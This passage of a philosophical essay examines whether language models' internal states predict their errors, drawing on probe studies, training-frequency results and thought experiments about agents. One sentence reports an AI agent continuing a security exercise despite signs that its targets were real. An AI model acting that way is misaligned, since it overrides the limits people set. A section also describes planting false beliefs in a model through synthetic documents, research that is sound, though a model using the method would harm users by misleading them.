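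Liu and colleagues then trained new networks on the coordinates as ordinary numbers, adding some noise to make the networks stable. They varied how many earlier positions a network could use. With 100 positions, probes could read the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, scoring about 0.998, and the forces less well, at about 0.9. With only two positions, probes read the forces better than the shape, scoring 0.999 on the forces.

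The arithmetic of motion suggests why. For a short time step, the next position is approximately

2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A network given only two positions has to work out the planet's acceleration from the force on it. In this simplified data, every sun pulled equally hard, so the force depended only on where the planet was. A network given a hundred positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and follow the curve.

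So the earlier failure was not a fixed limit of transformers, and both kinds of network had states that matched something real about orbits. The networks that saw more positions made better long-range predictions than those whose states matched Newton's forces, because fitting an ellipse is less sensitive to noise. Liu and colleagues expect a network that works with forces to cope better with situations unlike those it was trained on, but they did not test this.

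Shea and Williams require a map to explain success before it counts as representing something. By that standard, the ellipse is the better candidate for these predictions, but only if the networks use the quantities that the probes read. Liu and colleagues did not edit the activations to check this, although Li's group had done so with Othello.

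## Can a model's errors be predicted from its internal states?

Nothing inside the route planner could have shown which van would get stuck, because both copies were in the same states. Most of a model's errors are different, because its activations differ between a question it answers correctly and one it answers incorrectly in the same world. To a fair extent, researchers can tell from the activations which answer is wrong without looking anything up, so methodological solipsism can explain more of a model's successes and failures than the example of the two towns suggests.

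### Building a correctness probe

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, built probes that sort a model's answers into right and wrong. They proceeded as follows:

1. Ask the model questions with known answers, such as the capital of Connecticut, and let it reply in its own words.
2. Compare each reply with the answer key and label it right or wrong, leaving out questions that the model declines to answer.
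3. Record the activations at a chosen layer and token of the reply.
4. Train a simple classifier to predict the labels from the activations.
5. Test the classifier on questions it has not seen.

The researchers need the answer key to label the training data and score the test. After that, anyone can run the probe on a new answer using only the model's activations.

They scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. When Mistral 7B, a small open model, answered trivia questions, a probe on the last token of the reply scored 0.71, while a probe on the answer itself ("Hartford" in a longer sentence about Connecticut) scored 0.85. Probes on the answer scored between 0.83 and 0.95 across trivia, common-sense reasoning and mathematics, in both this model and one of Meta's Llama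 models.

Some of this information was available without reading the model's internal states. On trivia, the lowest score the model gave to any token of its answer predicted errors with an AUC of 0.75 for Mistral and 0.79 for Llama. A probe on the activations at the end of the question reached 0.76 for Mistral and 0.77 for Llama. The model had not yet written an answer at that point, so the probe was presumably detecting how well the model handles that kind of question.

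Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 replies to each trivia question and trained probes to recognize different patterns of error. The probes were good at recognizing questions to which the model gave more than ten different answers (0.84 to 0.90), but much worse at recognizing those to which it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time (0.59 to 0.67). Consistent mistakes seem to be harder to detect from the model's internal states than guesses.

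### Familiar names

Whether a model has come across the subject of a question before could help predict its errors. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a sign of this in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and dropped the rest. Then they searched the features found by sparse autoencoders for ones active on one group but not the other.

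The best features worked for all four kinds of subject. One was active on "LeBron James" and "Yellow Submarine", and another was active on "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and "Turquoise Submarine".

Both features affect what the model does. When the researchers turned up the "unknown" feature, the smaller model declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown subjects and also one about a famous basketball player. When they turned up the "known" feature, the model made up facts about Wilson Brown. Later layers retrieve facts about a name by attending to it, and the "unknown" feature appears to reduce that attention.

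We can describe this role without mentioning truth. Ferrando and colleagues tested the features on 283 songs released after the models' training, and the "unknown" features were active more often on these. Unlike "Turquoise Submarine", these songs exist, but the training text presumably contained little or nothing about any of them. So "unfamiliar" is a better label than "nonexistent". It is also a narrow label, because a duplicate of the model would have the same feature active even if the Beatles had recorded a "Turquoise Submarine" that nobody ever wrote about.

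Familiarity helps to predict errors because models often get facts wrong when their training text seldom mentions them, but it is far from a complete guide. Ferrando and colleagues measured a separate feature just before the model started its answer, and it distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of only 0.73. In ordinary text, the same feature activates on mentions of undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation.

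### Moving a probe to a new task

A probe that detects a general sign of error should also work on new kinds of questions. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten sets of questions and tested them on the other nine. Most of the scores were above 0.5, but they were generally little better than what the model's output scores alone could achieve. The exceptions were mostly between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of questions about facts. The researchers concluded that a model has several signs of error, each tied to a skill.

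Newer results are mixed. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) transfers probes between three sets of questions without retraining and compares them with a baseline that always guesses the more common label. In a Llama model, the probes' average margin over the baseline fell only from 18.9 to 15.2 percentage points after transfer. In Gemma and Qwen models, the transferred probes did worse than the baseline on average.

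Transfer can also work in only one direction. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), the probes predicted how a model would judge its own answers. A probe trained on judging whether one sentence follows from another scored 0.93 on trivia, but a probe trained on trivia scored 0.59 on the sentence task. According to *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), superficial changes in how a statement is presented make its truth harder to read from the activations. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), two probes scored below a simple rule based on length in all 20 runs.

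These failures are compatible with methodological solipsism. If a probe that predicts errors on trivia questions doesn't work on arithmetic, researchers can train another one for arithmetic, and both will read only internal states. But the failures make it less likely that either probe has found a state that accompanies errors in general.

### What is the probe detecting?

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) studied a related kind of probe, which sorts statements into true and false. They trained probes on plain statements about animals, cities, companies and the like, and tested them on statements about science. The probes were right 81% to 83% of the time. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they were right 37% to 41% of the time, which is worse than chance. Adding the original science statements and negated statements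 about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated science statements to only 53% to 60%.

More varied training would probably help, but Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that it can settle what a probe detects. Researchers need statements they can label confidently, and most of these are also widely believed, easy to check online and similar to textbook statements. A probe for "true and commonly believed" would pass every test that a probe for "true" passes. If the labels include a popular mistake, a probe for "commonly believed" might score higher than a probe for "true". Levinstein and Herrmann write that the probe is "learning to predict the label, not the actual truth-value".

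A thoroughgoing solipsist would like to do without the answer key. Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed a way to do this, in which a probe assigns a probability *p* to a statement *x*⁺ and to its negation *x*⁻, and training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

(1 − *p*(*x*⁺) − *p*(*x*⁻))² + min(*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻))²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second prevents the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. Neither term depends on which statements are true.

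When Levinstein and Herrmann tried this on a Llama model, the probes met the condition almost perfectly, but their accuracy was between 50% and 57%. The lowest possible score is 50%, because one can always swap the probe's two labels. In two of the three layers they tested, the probes had learned to detect whether a sentence contained a negation.

A better choice of sentences might prevent that shortcut, but consistency alone still can't pick out truth. For any property, the probability that a statement is true and has the property and the probability that it is false or lacks the property add up to 1, so a probe for "true and commonly believed" satisfies the formula as well as a probe for "true".

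A probe can also be accurate without showing what the model takes to be true. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a man whose uncle gives stock tips that are always wrong. The man forecasts prices very well by reversing the tips, but his forecasts are not his uncle's opinions, and the uncle still buys shares based on his own opinions.

### Truth and the model's opinion

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested one rival to truth, which is the model's opinion of its own answer. Models usually endorse their right answers and reject their wrong ones, so a probe trained on right and wrong answers might be detecting the model's opinion. Lu sampled eight answers to each question, some in mathematics and some asking for an actor's name. From each question with mixed results, Lu took one right and one wrong answer, asked the model whether it believed each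 was correct, and kept the cases in which it was confident both times. This gives four groups:

| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | A | B |
| Wrong answer | C | D |

An answer belongs in group C if the model gives 197 for 14 × 14 and then affirms it, and in group B if the model gives 196 and then rejects it. A probe for truth should rank group B above group C, and a probe for the model's own assessment should do the reverse.

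Lu averaged the activations in each group and used the averages to calculate a direction for each candidate:

opinion = ((A − B) + (C − D)) / 2

truth = ((A − C) + (B − D)) / 2

Lu then calculated the directions from the mathematics questions and tested them on the actor questions, and the other way round, in four open models. In all eight tests, the opinion direction sorted the answers in groups B and C by the model's opinion, with AUCs from 0.57 to 0.93. The truth direction, which was meant to sort the same answers by whether they were right, had AUCs from 0.17 to 0.44. An AUC below 0.5 means that it tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that the model rejected. A direction calculated from right and wrong labels alone, as in an ordinary correctness probe, also followed the model's opinion in every test.

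These results cover only confident judgments, simple averages and models with at most 14 billion weights. In one of the models, the truth direction did work within mathematics. Lu didn't alter the activations to test whether the model uses either direction. Still, a solipsist can accept what carried over between tasks, because the weights and the context determine what the model will say about its own answer. A probe that reads this will predict errors to the extent that the model's opinions of its answers are correct.

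### False facts that behave like true ones

If probes follow the model's opinions, researchers should be able to change a probe's verdict by changing an opinion without changing the facts. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this by planting false claims in Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. One claim was that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A language model wrote news articles, textbooks and academic papers that treated the claim as true, and the researchers trained Llama on 40,000 of these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

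The researchers tested whether models trained in this way used the false claims in new tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and in estimates that the claims would affect only indirectly, such as a bakery's equipment budget. The models mostly used the claims. They usually kept to a claim even when the researchers told them that their recent training had contained something false, or when a second model argued against the claim over four turns. A reasoning model that had learned the claim that cakes should be baked at 450°F noted that 350°F was the common advice but still chose 450°F.

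The researchers then trained a standard truth probe on general knowledge and applied it to the planted claims. For most of them, the probe classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false. These classifications were wrong about baking, but they were a good guide to how the model would behave.

Slocum and colleagues ran a stricter test of whether any simple probe could tell planted falsehoods from truths. They planted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller Llama model, added 20 subjects that they had left alone, and trained probes on 59 of the 60 subjects at a time. The probes caught most of the false claims, but they missed three of the five invented events dated before the model's original training and all of those dated after it, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS, a group of emerging economies.

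The probes may have detected the other planted claims through traces of the artificial documents' wording rather than through the claims' falsity, since those documents contained more words that express surprise than ordinary web pages do. The planted claims also differed in how well they fitted with what the model had already learned. After training on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, a model applied the law to physics problems but could identify it as false when it had to criticize a text containing it. Conflict between a model's own states is internal, so a solipsist can use it to predict which claims the model will give up.

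Models give up claims more easily when the claims appear only in the prompt. In the study by Slocum and colleagues, prompted models also fooled the standard probe, but they often gave up the claims when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training that makes a model more willing to accept such claims, but the model still doesn't maintain them through several turns of push-back.

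For the most plausible events, then, the model's states for a true claim and a false one can be inseparable by any simple probe. Fodor accepted this when he gave up a psychology of knowledge and kept one of belief. A more complicated probe might find some difference, but it would be a difference in how the model acquired the two claims, while the truth about whether Indonesia withdrew its application depends on what Indonesia did.

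### A frozen model in a changing world

Facts can also change after training, as in the example in which Poland moved its capital. Suppose a company tests a new model on 1,000 questions and it gets 800 right. Over the next two years, 100 of the facts behind those 800 answers change, as mayors lose elections and companies get new owners. Without retraining the model, the company asks the same 1,000 questions in the same words, with the same random numbers. Every activation and reply is the same as before, but only 700 answers are now right, so accuracy has fallen from 80% to 70%. For each of the 100 changed facts, the two runs are internal duplicates, but only the first is right.

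Now suppose the company also built a correctness probe when it released the model. The probe then flagged 150 of the 200 wrong answers and 80 of the 800 right ones as doubtful. Two years later it flags the same 230 answers, because its score depends only on the activations. If the changes fall evenly across the right answers, and no wrong answer becomes right by luck, the results are as follows.

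| | At release | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 800 of 1,000 | 700 of 1,000 |
| Answers that the probe flags | 230 | 230 |
| Share of wrong answers flagged | 150 of 200 (75%) | 160 of 300 (53%) |
| Share of unflagged answers that are right | 720 of 770 (94%) | 630 of 770 (82%) |

The probe still responds to the same property of the activations as it did at release, but that property now coincides with truth less often. An engineer who inspected the probe would therefore find no fault in it.

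In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) studied real cases of this kind in six models whose training data ended between September 2022 and June 2024. They asked the models who headed governments, coached teams, chaired organizations and owned companies, and checked the answers against an April 2026 copy of Wikidata, a public database of facts. For example, Llama 2, whose training data ended in September 2022, named Tom Wolf as the governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, though Josh Shapiro had replaced him by then.

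Existing measures of correctness and uncertainty performed close to chance at detecting facts that had changed, with average AUCs from 0.49 to 0.57. Models tend to give outdated answers with some confidence, since they are recalling something that used to be true. On average, 55% of these answers passed a filter meant to remove uncertain replies, and 31% had higher confidence than the typical correct answer.

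Elbadry and colleagues then trained a probe directly on which facts had changed, and it scored between 0.83 and 0.95. The probe can't have detected the changes themselves, because the models had no information about events after their training. If Wolf had stayed in office after Llama 2's training data ended, the model would have been in the same state when it answered the question, and the probe would have given the same output. At best, the activations can show that a fact is the kind that tends to change.

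Some of their own findings fit this reading. They think the direction the probe relies on reflects how strongly rival names compete when the model recalls an answer, and a job that changes hands often would plausibly have more rival names. When they removed a direction of this kind from Llama 2, none of 300 answers changed, so the model doesn't seem to rely on it.

They also asked pairs of models the same questions about facts that had changed after one model's training ended but before the other's did. The model with the older data nearly always got the higher score, which they take as evidence that the probe detects each model's own state of knowledge. This may be right, but each model had its own probe, trained on its own labels, so some of the difference could come from the probes. The labels also depend on the date of the database. With a copy from a year earlier, some of the same activations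 would have been labeled as belonging to unchanged facts.

So the success of correctness probes is compatible with the argument from the two towns, which concerns identical runs in different circumstances. A probe's score measures something inside the model that correlated with correct answers when someone last checked them. To learn whether it still does for a question about Pennsylvania's governor, someone has to find out who holds the office now and compare that person with the one named in the reply. They can do this by reading the reply in the ordinary way, whether or not the activations behind it are about anyone.

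## Do facts about the world predict behavior that internal descriptions miss?

Fred is deciding whether to walk across an open space or along a city street. If people tend to avoid wide open spaces, whatever they call them, we can predict that Fred will take the street. We don't need to know whether he thinks of the space as "that" or as "Copley Square". Block gave this example as an exception to his view that narrow meaning predicts behavior better. He added that a wide description can be used to predict behavior only to the extent that lawlike relations hold between the world and what people think and do.

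A complete internal description of Fred, combined with what he can see, would also predict his choice. But we don't have one, and we would need another for each of his neighbors, whereas anyone can find the open spaces on a map. The wide description is therefore more useful, though it is less reliable in unusual conditions such as thick fog, when Fred may walk into the square because he can't see it.

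We can predict what language models do in the same way. Suppose a model refuses to give the lethal dose of a certain drug, whether the user writes its brand name, its chemical name or its name in Greek. "It refuses questions about that drug" is a good rule. But if dealers invented a new name for the drug last month, the model may answer a question that uses that name. The rule worked because the training text had connected the drug with its older names.

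### Triggers and wiring

Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, distinguishes two kinds of cause, which helps show what an outside fact explains in such cases. A triggering cause comes before an effect and regularly produces it, while a structuring cause makes the trigger have that effect. Moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

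Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate the difference with a garage door that opens by itself on a warm day. The heat bent a metal strip in a thermostat, which closed a circuit and started the door's motor. No amount of added detail about this process will explain why somebody connected the thermostat to the garage door instead of the furnace. Perhaps the owner wanted to cool the house or let the dog out, or perhaps it was a joke.

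Dretske used the distinction to explain how the content of a mental state could matter if biology explains every movement of the body. His example was a rat that gets food for pressing a lever, but only when a light is on. Before training, the light causes some state in the rat's brain that has no effect on its paw. During training, the state comes to control the pressing, because it indicates that the light is on. Dretske held that this is how the state comes to represent the light.

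Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, objects that we aren't asking about people's past when we explain what they do by their reasons. Even if we were convinced that someone had existed for only five minutes, we would still explain his behavior this way. Ludwig also argues that, on Dretske's account, the rat's state represents the light only once it already controls the paw, so the fact that it represents the light can't explain how it gained that control. Another common complaint, according to *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003), is that Dretske explained why a type of state causes a type of movement, but not what content contributes on a single occasion.

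These objections concern Dretske's theory of content, but we can use his distinction without accepting that theory. A model's context is the triggering cause of its reply, and its training is the structuring cause. If we know the weights and the context, a fact that mattered only during training can't improve our prediction of the reply. It can help a great deal if we don't know the weights, or if we want to know why they are as they are.

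### Williamson's burglar

In 2000 the philosopher Timothy Williamson argued, contrary to Fodor and Stich, that knowledge sometimes explains an action better than belief does. Logins, in *Persistent burglars and knocks on doors*, defends the argument and quotes its main example. A burglar spends all night ransacking a house, even though staying longer raises his risk of discovery. Williamson explains this by saying that the burglar knew there was a diamond in the house.

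Saying only that the burglar had a true belief would, he thought, be a worse explanation. Someone might have told the burglar there was a diamond under the bed, when the only diamond was in a drawer. The burglar would then have believed, correctly, that the house contained a diamond, but would probably have left after looking under the bed. If he knew about the diamond, his belief didn't depend on such a mistake, so he was more likely to stay.

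Williamson's other example is a visitor who knocks while you hide indoors. To predict whether he will take offense when you don't answer, you ask whether he knows you are in. If he only believes you are in, even correctly, he may change his mind when nobody answers.

Magnus and Cohen (2003), in *Williamson on Knowledge and Psychological Explanation*, reply that a true belief that will survive scrutiny predicts the visitor's reaction as well as knowledge does. It might even predict better, because people can forget what they know. Logins answers that if they mean a stubborn belief, many people who know things are not stubborn. If they mean a belief that is secure whatever the person later discovers, they seem to be describing knowledge.

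Jens Kipper proposed another rival explanation, that the burglar believed the diamond was there throughout the night. This belief correlates more closely with his search than his knowledge at the door does. Logins objects that Williamson asked what in the initial situation led to the long search. A state can last as long as an action without causing it. If Logins walks around his office all afternoon while digesting his lunch, the digestion doesn't make him walk.

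A case from Bernard Molyneux bears more directly on methodological solipsism. Just before the burglar reaches the house, an exact physical duplicate replaces him. Molyneux thinks the duplicate doesn't know there is a diamond in the house, but the duplicate still ransacks it all night. Logins replies that knowledge can explain some searches without explaining all of them. Still, if two burglars are exactly alike at the door and only one gives up early, the difference must come from chance or from what happens to them afterwards.

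### Agents on long tasks

Two copies of a model can begin a long task in exactly the same state. Suppose two companies each ask an agent to recover a lost database, and both agents read the same note, which mentions a backup somewhere on the company's servers. The first company has the backup, but at the second, someone erased it last year, and traces remain in the logs.

Suppose also that in each hour the chance that the agent reads something that makes it give up is 2% at the first company and 20% at the second. The chance that it has not given up after eight hours is then

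first company: 0.98⁸ ≈ 0.85

second company: 0.80⁸ ≈ 0.17

These numbers are invented. Because the agents started in the same state, no description of them at the start could predict such a difference, but someone who knew which company had the backup could.

Williamson might say that the first agent knew there was a backup. If it did know, we would have reason to expect that it won't come across evidence that there wasn't one. But the forecast above uses only the existence of the backup and the contents of the logs. *Williamson on Knowledge, Action, and Causation* (Steglich-Petersen 2010) concludes that knowledge can be essential to the power of a causal explanation without being a cause, and this seems right for the agent.

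A solipsist can explain each step of both searches, because the backup affects the agent only through a long series of triggers in its context. This is a version of the "internal role plus the facts" reply to the argument about the two vans, but here the facts help determine what the agent does, as well as whether it succeeds. Forecasting eight hours of work from the first minute therefore requires knowing what the agent will find.

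The evidence also has to change what the agent does. Claude Mythos 5 continued Anthropic's security exercise despite many signs that its targets were real, so anyone who expected it to stop for that reason would have been wrong. How well facts about an agent's surroundings predict whether it will persist depends on the internal role that evidence of those facts plays.

When a model answers a single question without tools, nothing it writes can bring in new evidence before the run ends, so this kind of correction can't happen.

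### Reaching for a particular glass

Peacocke held that only a thought about the man in the garden could explain pointing at him. Crawford's *In Defence of Object-Dependent Thoughts* defends a similar claim about intentional actions on objects in general. Ralph has just mowed the lawn on a hot day and reaches for a glass of lemonade on the kitchen counter. His duplicate, Twin Ralph, makes the same movement toward a glass he is hallucinating. Harold Noonan explained Ralph's action by the thoughts the two men share, together with the presence of the glass.

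Crawford responds with the example of a third man, Lucky Ralph, who also hallucinates a glass of lemonade. By chance, a real glass that he doesn't see is in exactly the same place, so he picks it up. Noonan's explanation is the same for Lucky Ralph as for Ralph, but only Ralph picked up the glass intentionally. Crawford concludes that Noonan's explanation leaves out Ralph's thoughts about that particular glass.

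We need less than this only to predict what the men will do. Crawford points out that if the lemonade had been on the other counter, Ralph would have gone there. Lucky Ralph would have reached for the same spot as before. To predict this difference, we need to know that the glass affects Ralph but not Lucky Ralph, and we can know that without knowing what either man's thoughts are about.

Agents can differ in the same way. Suppose an agent asks for a list of the files in a folder, receives the current list and writes a command to delete "draft2.txt". A second copy of the agent receives a list saved last week, which happens to match the folder's current contents. The two runs are internal duplicates, and both delete a real file. But if someone had renamed the file this morning, the first agent would have seen the new name, while the second would have written a command using the old one. An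 engineer can tell which agent has the current list by examining the software around the model, but not by examining the activations.

Another of Crawford's objections concerns what people intend to do. Ralph's wife has poisoned the lemonade, so when he drinks it he also drinks poison, although he intends only to drink lemonade. Crawford doubts that combining internal states with facts about the surroundings can separate these two descriptions, because Ralph's surroundings make both true. For a language model agent, internal states may be enough to separate such descriptions. Suppose a user tells an agent to clear out old drafts, and one of them is the only copy of a thesis. The agent's context contains the words "old drafts" and nothing about a thesis, so we can tell which description matches its instructions without looking at the disk.

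### How often a fact appears in the training text

The backup could affect the agent while it worked. Other outside facts affect a model only during training. One of them, how rare a concept is in the training text, predicts many of the model's errors. According to *PhantomBench* (2026), it is well established that models are more likely to make up information about rarer concepts.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

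They proved that some errors of this kind are to be expected even if the training text contains no mistakes. The proof compares writing statements with sorting them. Take a pile of statements in which half are true ones, drawn as they occur in the training text, and half are false ones chosen at random. Use the model to sort the pile, by accepting a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of possible false statements. If *m* is the share of the pile that this rule sorts wrongly, then the share of false statements in what the model writes is at least

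2*m* − *V*/*E* − δ

Here *V* is the number of true statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and their total probability in the training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after a model's initial training on text.

Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so *V*/*E* is about 0.003. Suppose the rule sorts 10% of the pile wrongly and δ is 0.01. Then at least 0.20 − 0.003 − 0.01 = 0.187, or about 19%, of the birthdays the model writes are false. If the model had learned nothing about birthdays, the rule would sort about half of the pile wrongly, and almost every birthday the model wrote would be false.

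People's birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only from text that mentions them. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a model's error rate on such facts after initial training should be at least the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 200 of 1,000 birthdays appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

An old statistical method uses the number of things seen only once to estimate how much is still unseen. If 20 of your first 100 bird sightings were of species you saw only once, there is roughly a 20% chance that your next bird will be a species you haven't seen. Similarly, if many facts appear only once in a text, many others probably don't appear at all.

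The bound applies to a model that has learned to imitate its training text. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it imitates the text badly. In later training, companies could reward models for admitting uncertainty, but Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests give no credit for this, which encourages guessing.

In Dretske's terms, the frequency of a fact in the training text is a structuring cause. The model can't count the mentions of Kalai's birthday when someone asks about it, but because there were few of them in training, its weights favor no date strongly or favor the wrong one. If this is right, frequency should add little to a prediction that already uses the model's internal states.

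Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, came close to testing this with RedPajama, a family of open models whose training text is public. They counted how often short sequences of tokens from each question and answer appeared in 1.3 trillion tokens of that text. They then tried to predict which answers were wrong, both from the average probability the model gave to the tokens of its own answer alone and with the counts and the probability of the question added.

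The probability of the answer was the best single predictor on all three sets of questions, and the counts were mostly weak by themselves. On trivia questions, the best classifier using only this probability was right 77.6% of the time, and adding the other information raised this to 78.1%. On NQ-Open, another question set, the best results rose from 64% to 73%, although the lower figure varied a lot between repetitions. The gain on NQ-Open doesn't show that the counts contain anything a correctness probe would miss, because the average probability is a single number that leaves out most of what is in the activations.

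Frequency in the training text can also favor an answer that contradicts the prompt. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) estimates how strongly the text favors a name by multiplying the name's share of mentions by the fraction of those mentions that concern the matter in question. Suppose a story credits a discovery to an obscure chemist and we ask the model who made it. If Einstein receives 2% of all mentions of scientists, and 10% of those concern discoveries, his score is 0.2%. If the chemist receives 0.01%, half of them about discoveries, her score is 0.005%. The training text then favors Einstein by 40 to 1, although the story names the chemist. Someone with only the training text could predict which wrong name the model is likely to give.

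These frequencies are facts about the text, and they don't have to match the world. Kalai and colleagues note that their bound also holds if any statement the training data doesn't support counts as an error. If a book gave everybody a false birthday, a model trained on it would have the same trouble with people the book mentioned only once. *PhantomBench* provides more direct evidence, because it compares rare concepts with invented ones. Models treat a rare disease much like an invented one, although only the rare one makes people ill. The training text says little or nothing about either.

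### Do models become alike because they share a world?

In their "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed that models develop increasingly similar internal states as they improve, because any sufficiently capable model will come to approximate the same reality. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain how Huh and colleagues measured this. They calculated how similar each model's activations were for every pair of inputs, then compared those similarities across models. For example, two models are aligned if both treat a cat and a dog as close together and a truck as far from both, even if their activations look nothing alike as lists of numbers. Huh and colleagues found that this alignment grew as models became larger and better, even between models with different designs and between text and image models.

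If the hypothesis is true, a fact about the world predicts roughly how the states of the next good model will be arranged, which we couldn't learn by examining one model. The shared reality would be a structuring cause of those states. Once we had the new model and its activations, its resemblance to other models wouldn't help us predict its replies.

The evidence now looks weaker. Landau and Keren report that Gröger and colleagues proved in a 2026 study that larger models offer more opportunities for chance correlations. When Gröger and colleagues controlled for this, many of the alignment effects disappeared. Some modest forms of alignment remained, and they took this to mean that models may converge on local structures useful for particular tasks.

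Landau and Keren also object that alignment can't show what a model's states represent. Two models could respond alike to dogs, and to a horse in poor light, and as with the frog, it would still be unclear whether their states represent dogs or a broader category that includes horses in poor light. They suggest that a more modest version of the hypothesis would avoid the leap from alignment to reality by claiming only that models come to share a statistical picture of whatever produces their data.

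If both models learned from text, we may not need even that much. Companies train on many of the same web pages, and Karkada and colleagues showed that the circle of months in models' activations can arise from which words people use together. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, distinguishes a state that carries information about something, as smoke does about fire, from one that compresses statistical patterns in data. A model's states can do both, because text carries information about what people write about. But two text models can become alike by compressing the same text, even if that text is inaccurate.

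Alignment between a text model and an image model is better evidence for a shared world, because photographs and sentences are linked by the things they show or describe. It isn't conclusive, since people also choose what to photograph, and a model may learn those choices.

Some training depends on the world more directly. When a company trains a model to write programs, it can run each program and reward the model only if the program works. The model is then in much the same position as Dretske's rat, which got food only when the light was on. Its states come to control what it writes partly because they track what a computer will do with the program. The computer's behavior is the outside fact that explains their role, and it can correct the model even when everything people have written about that computer is wrong.
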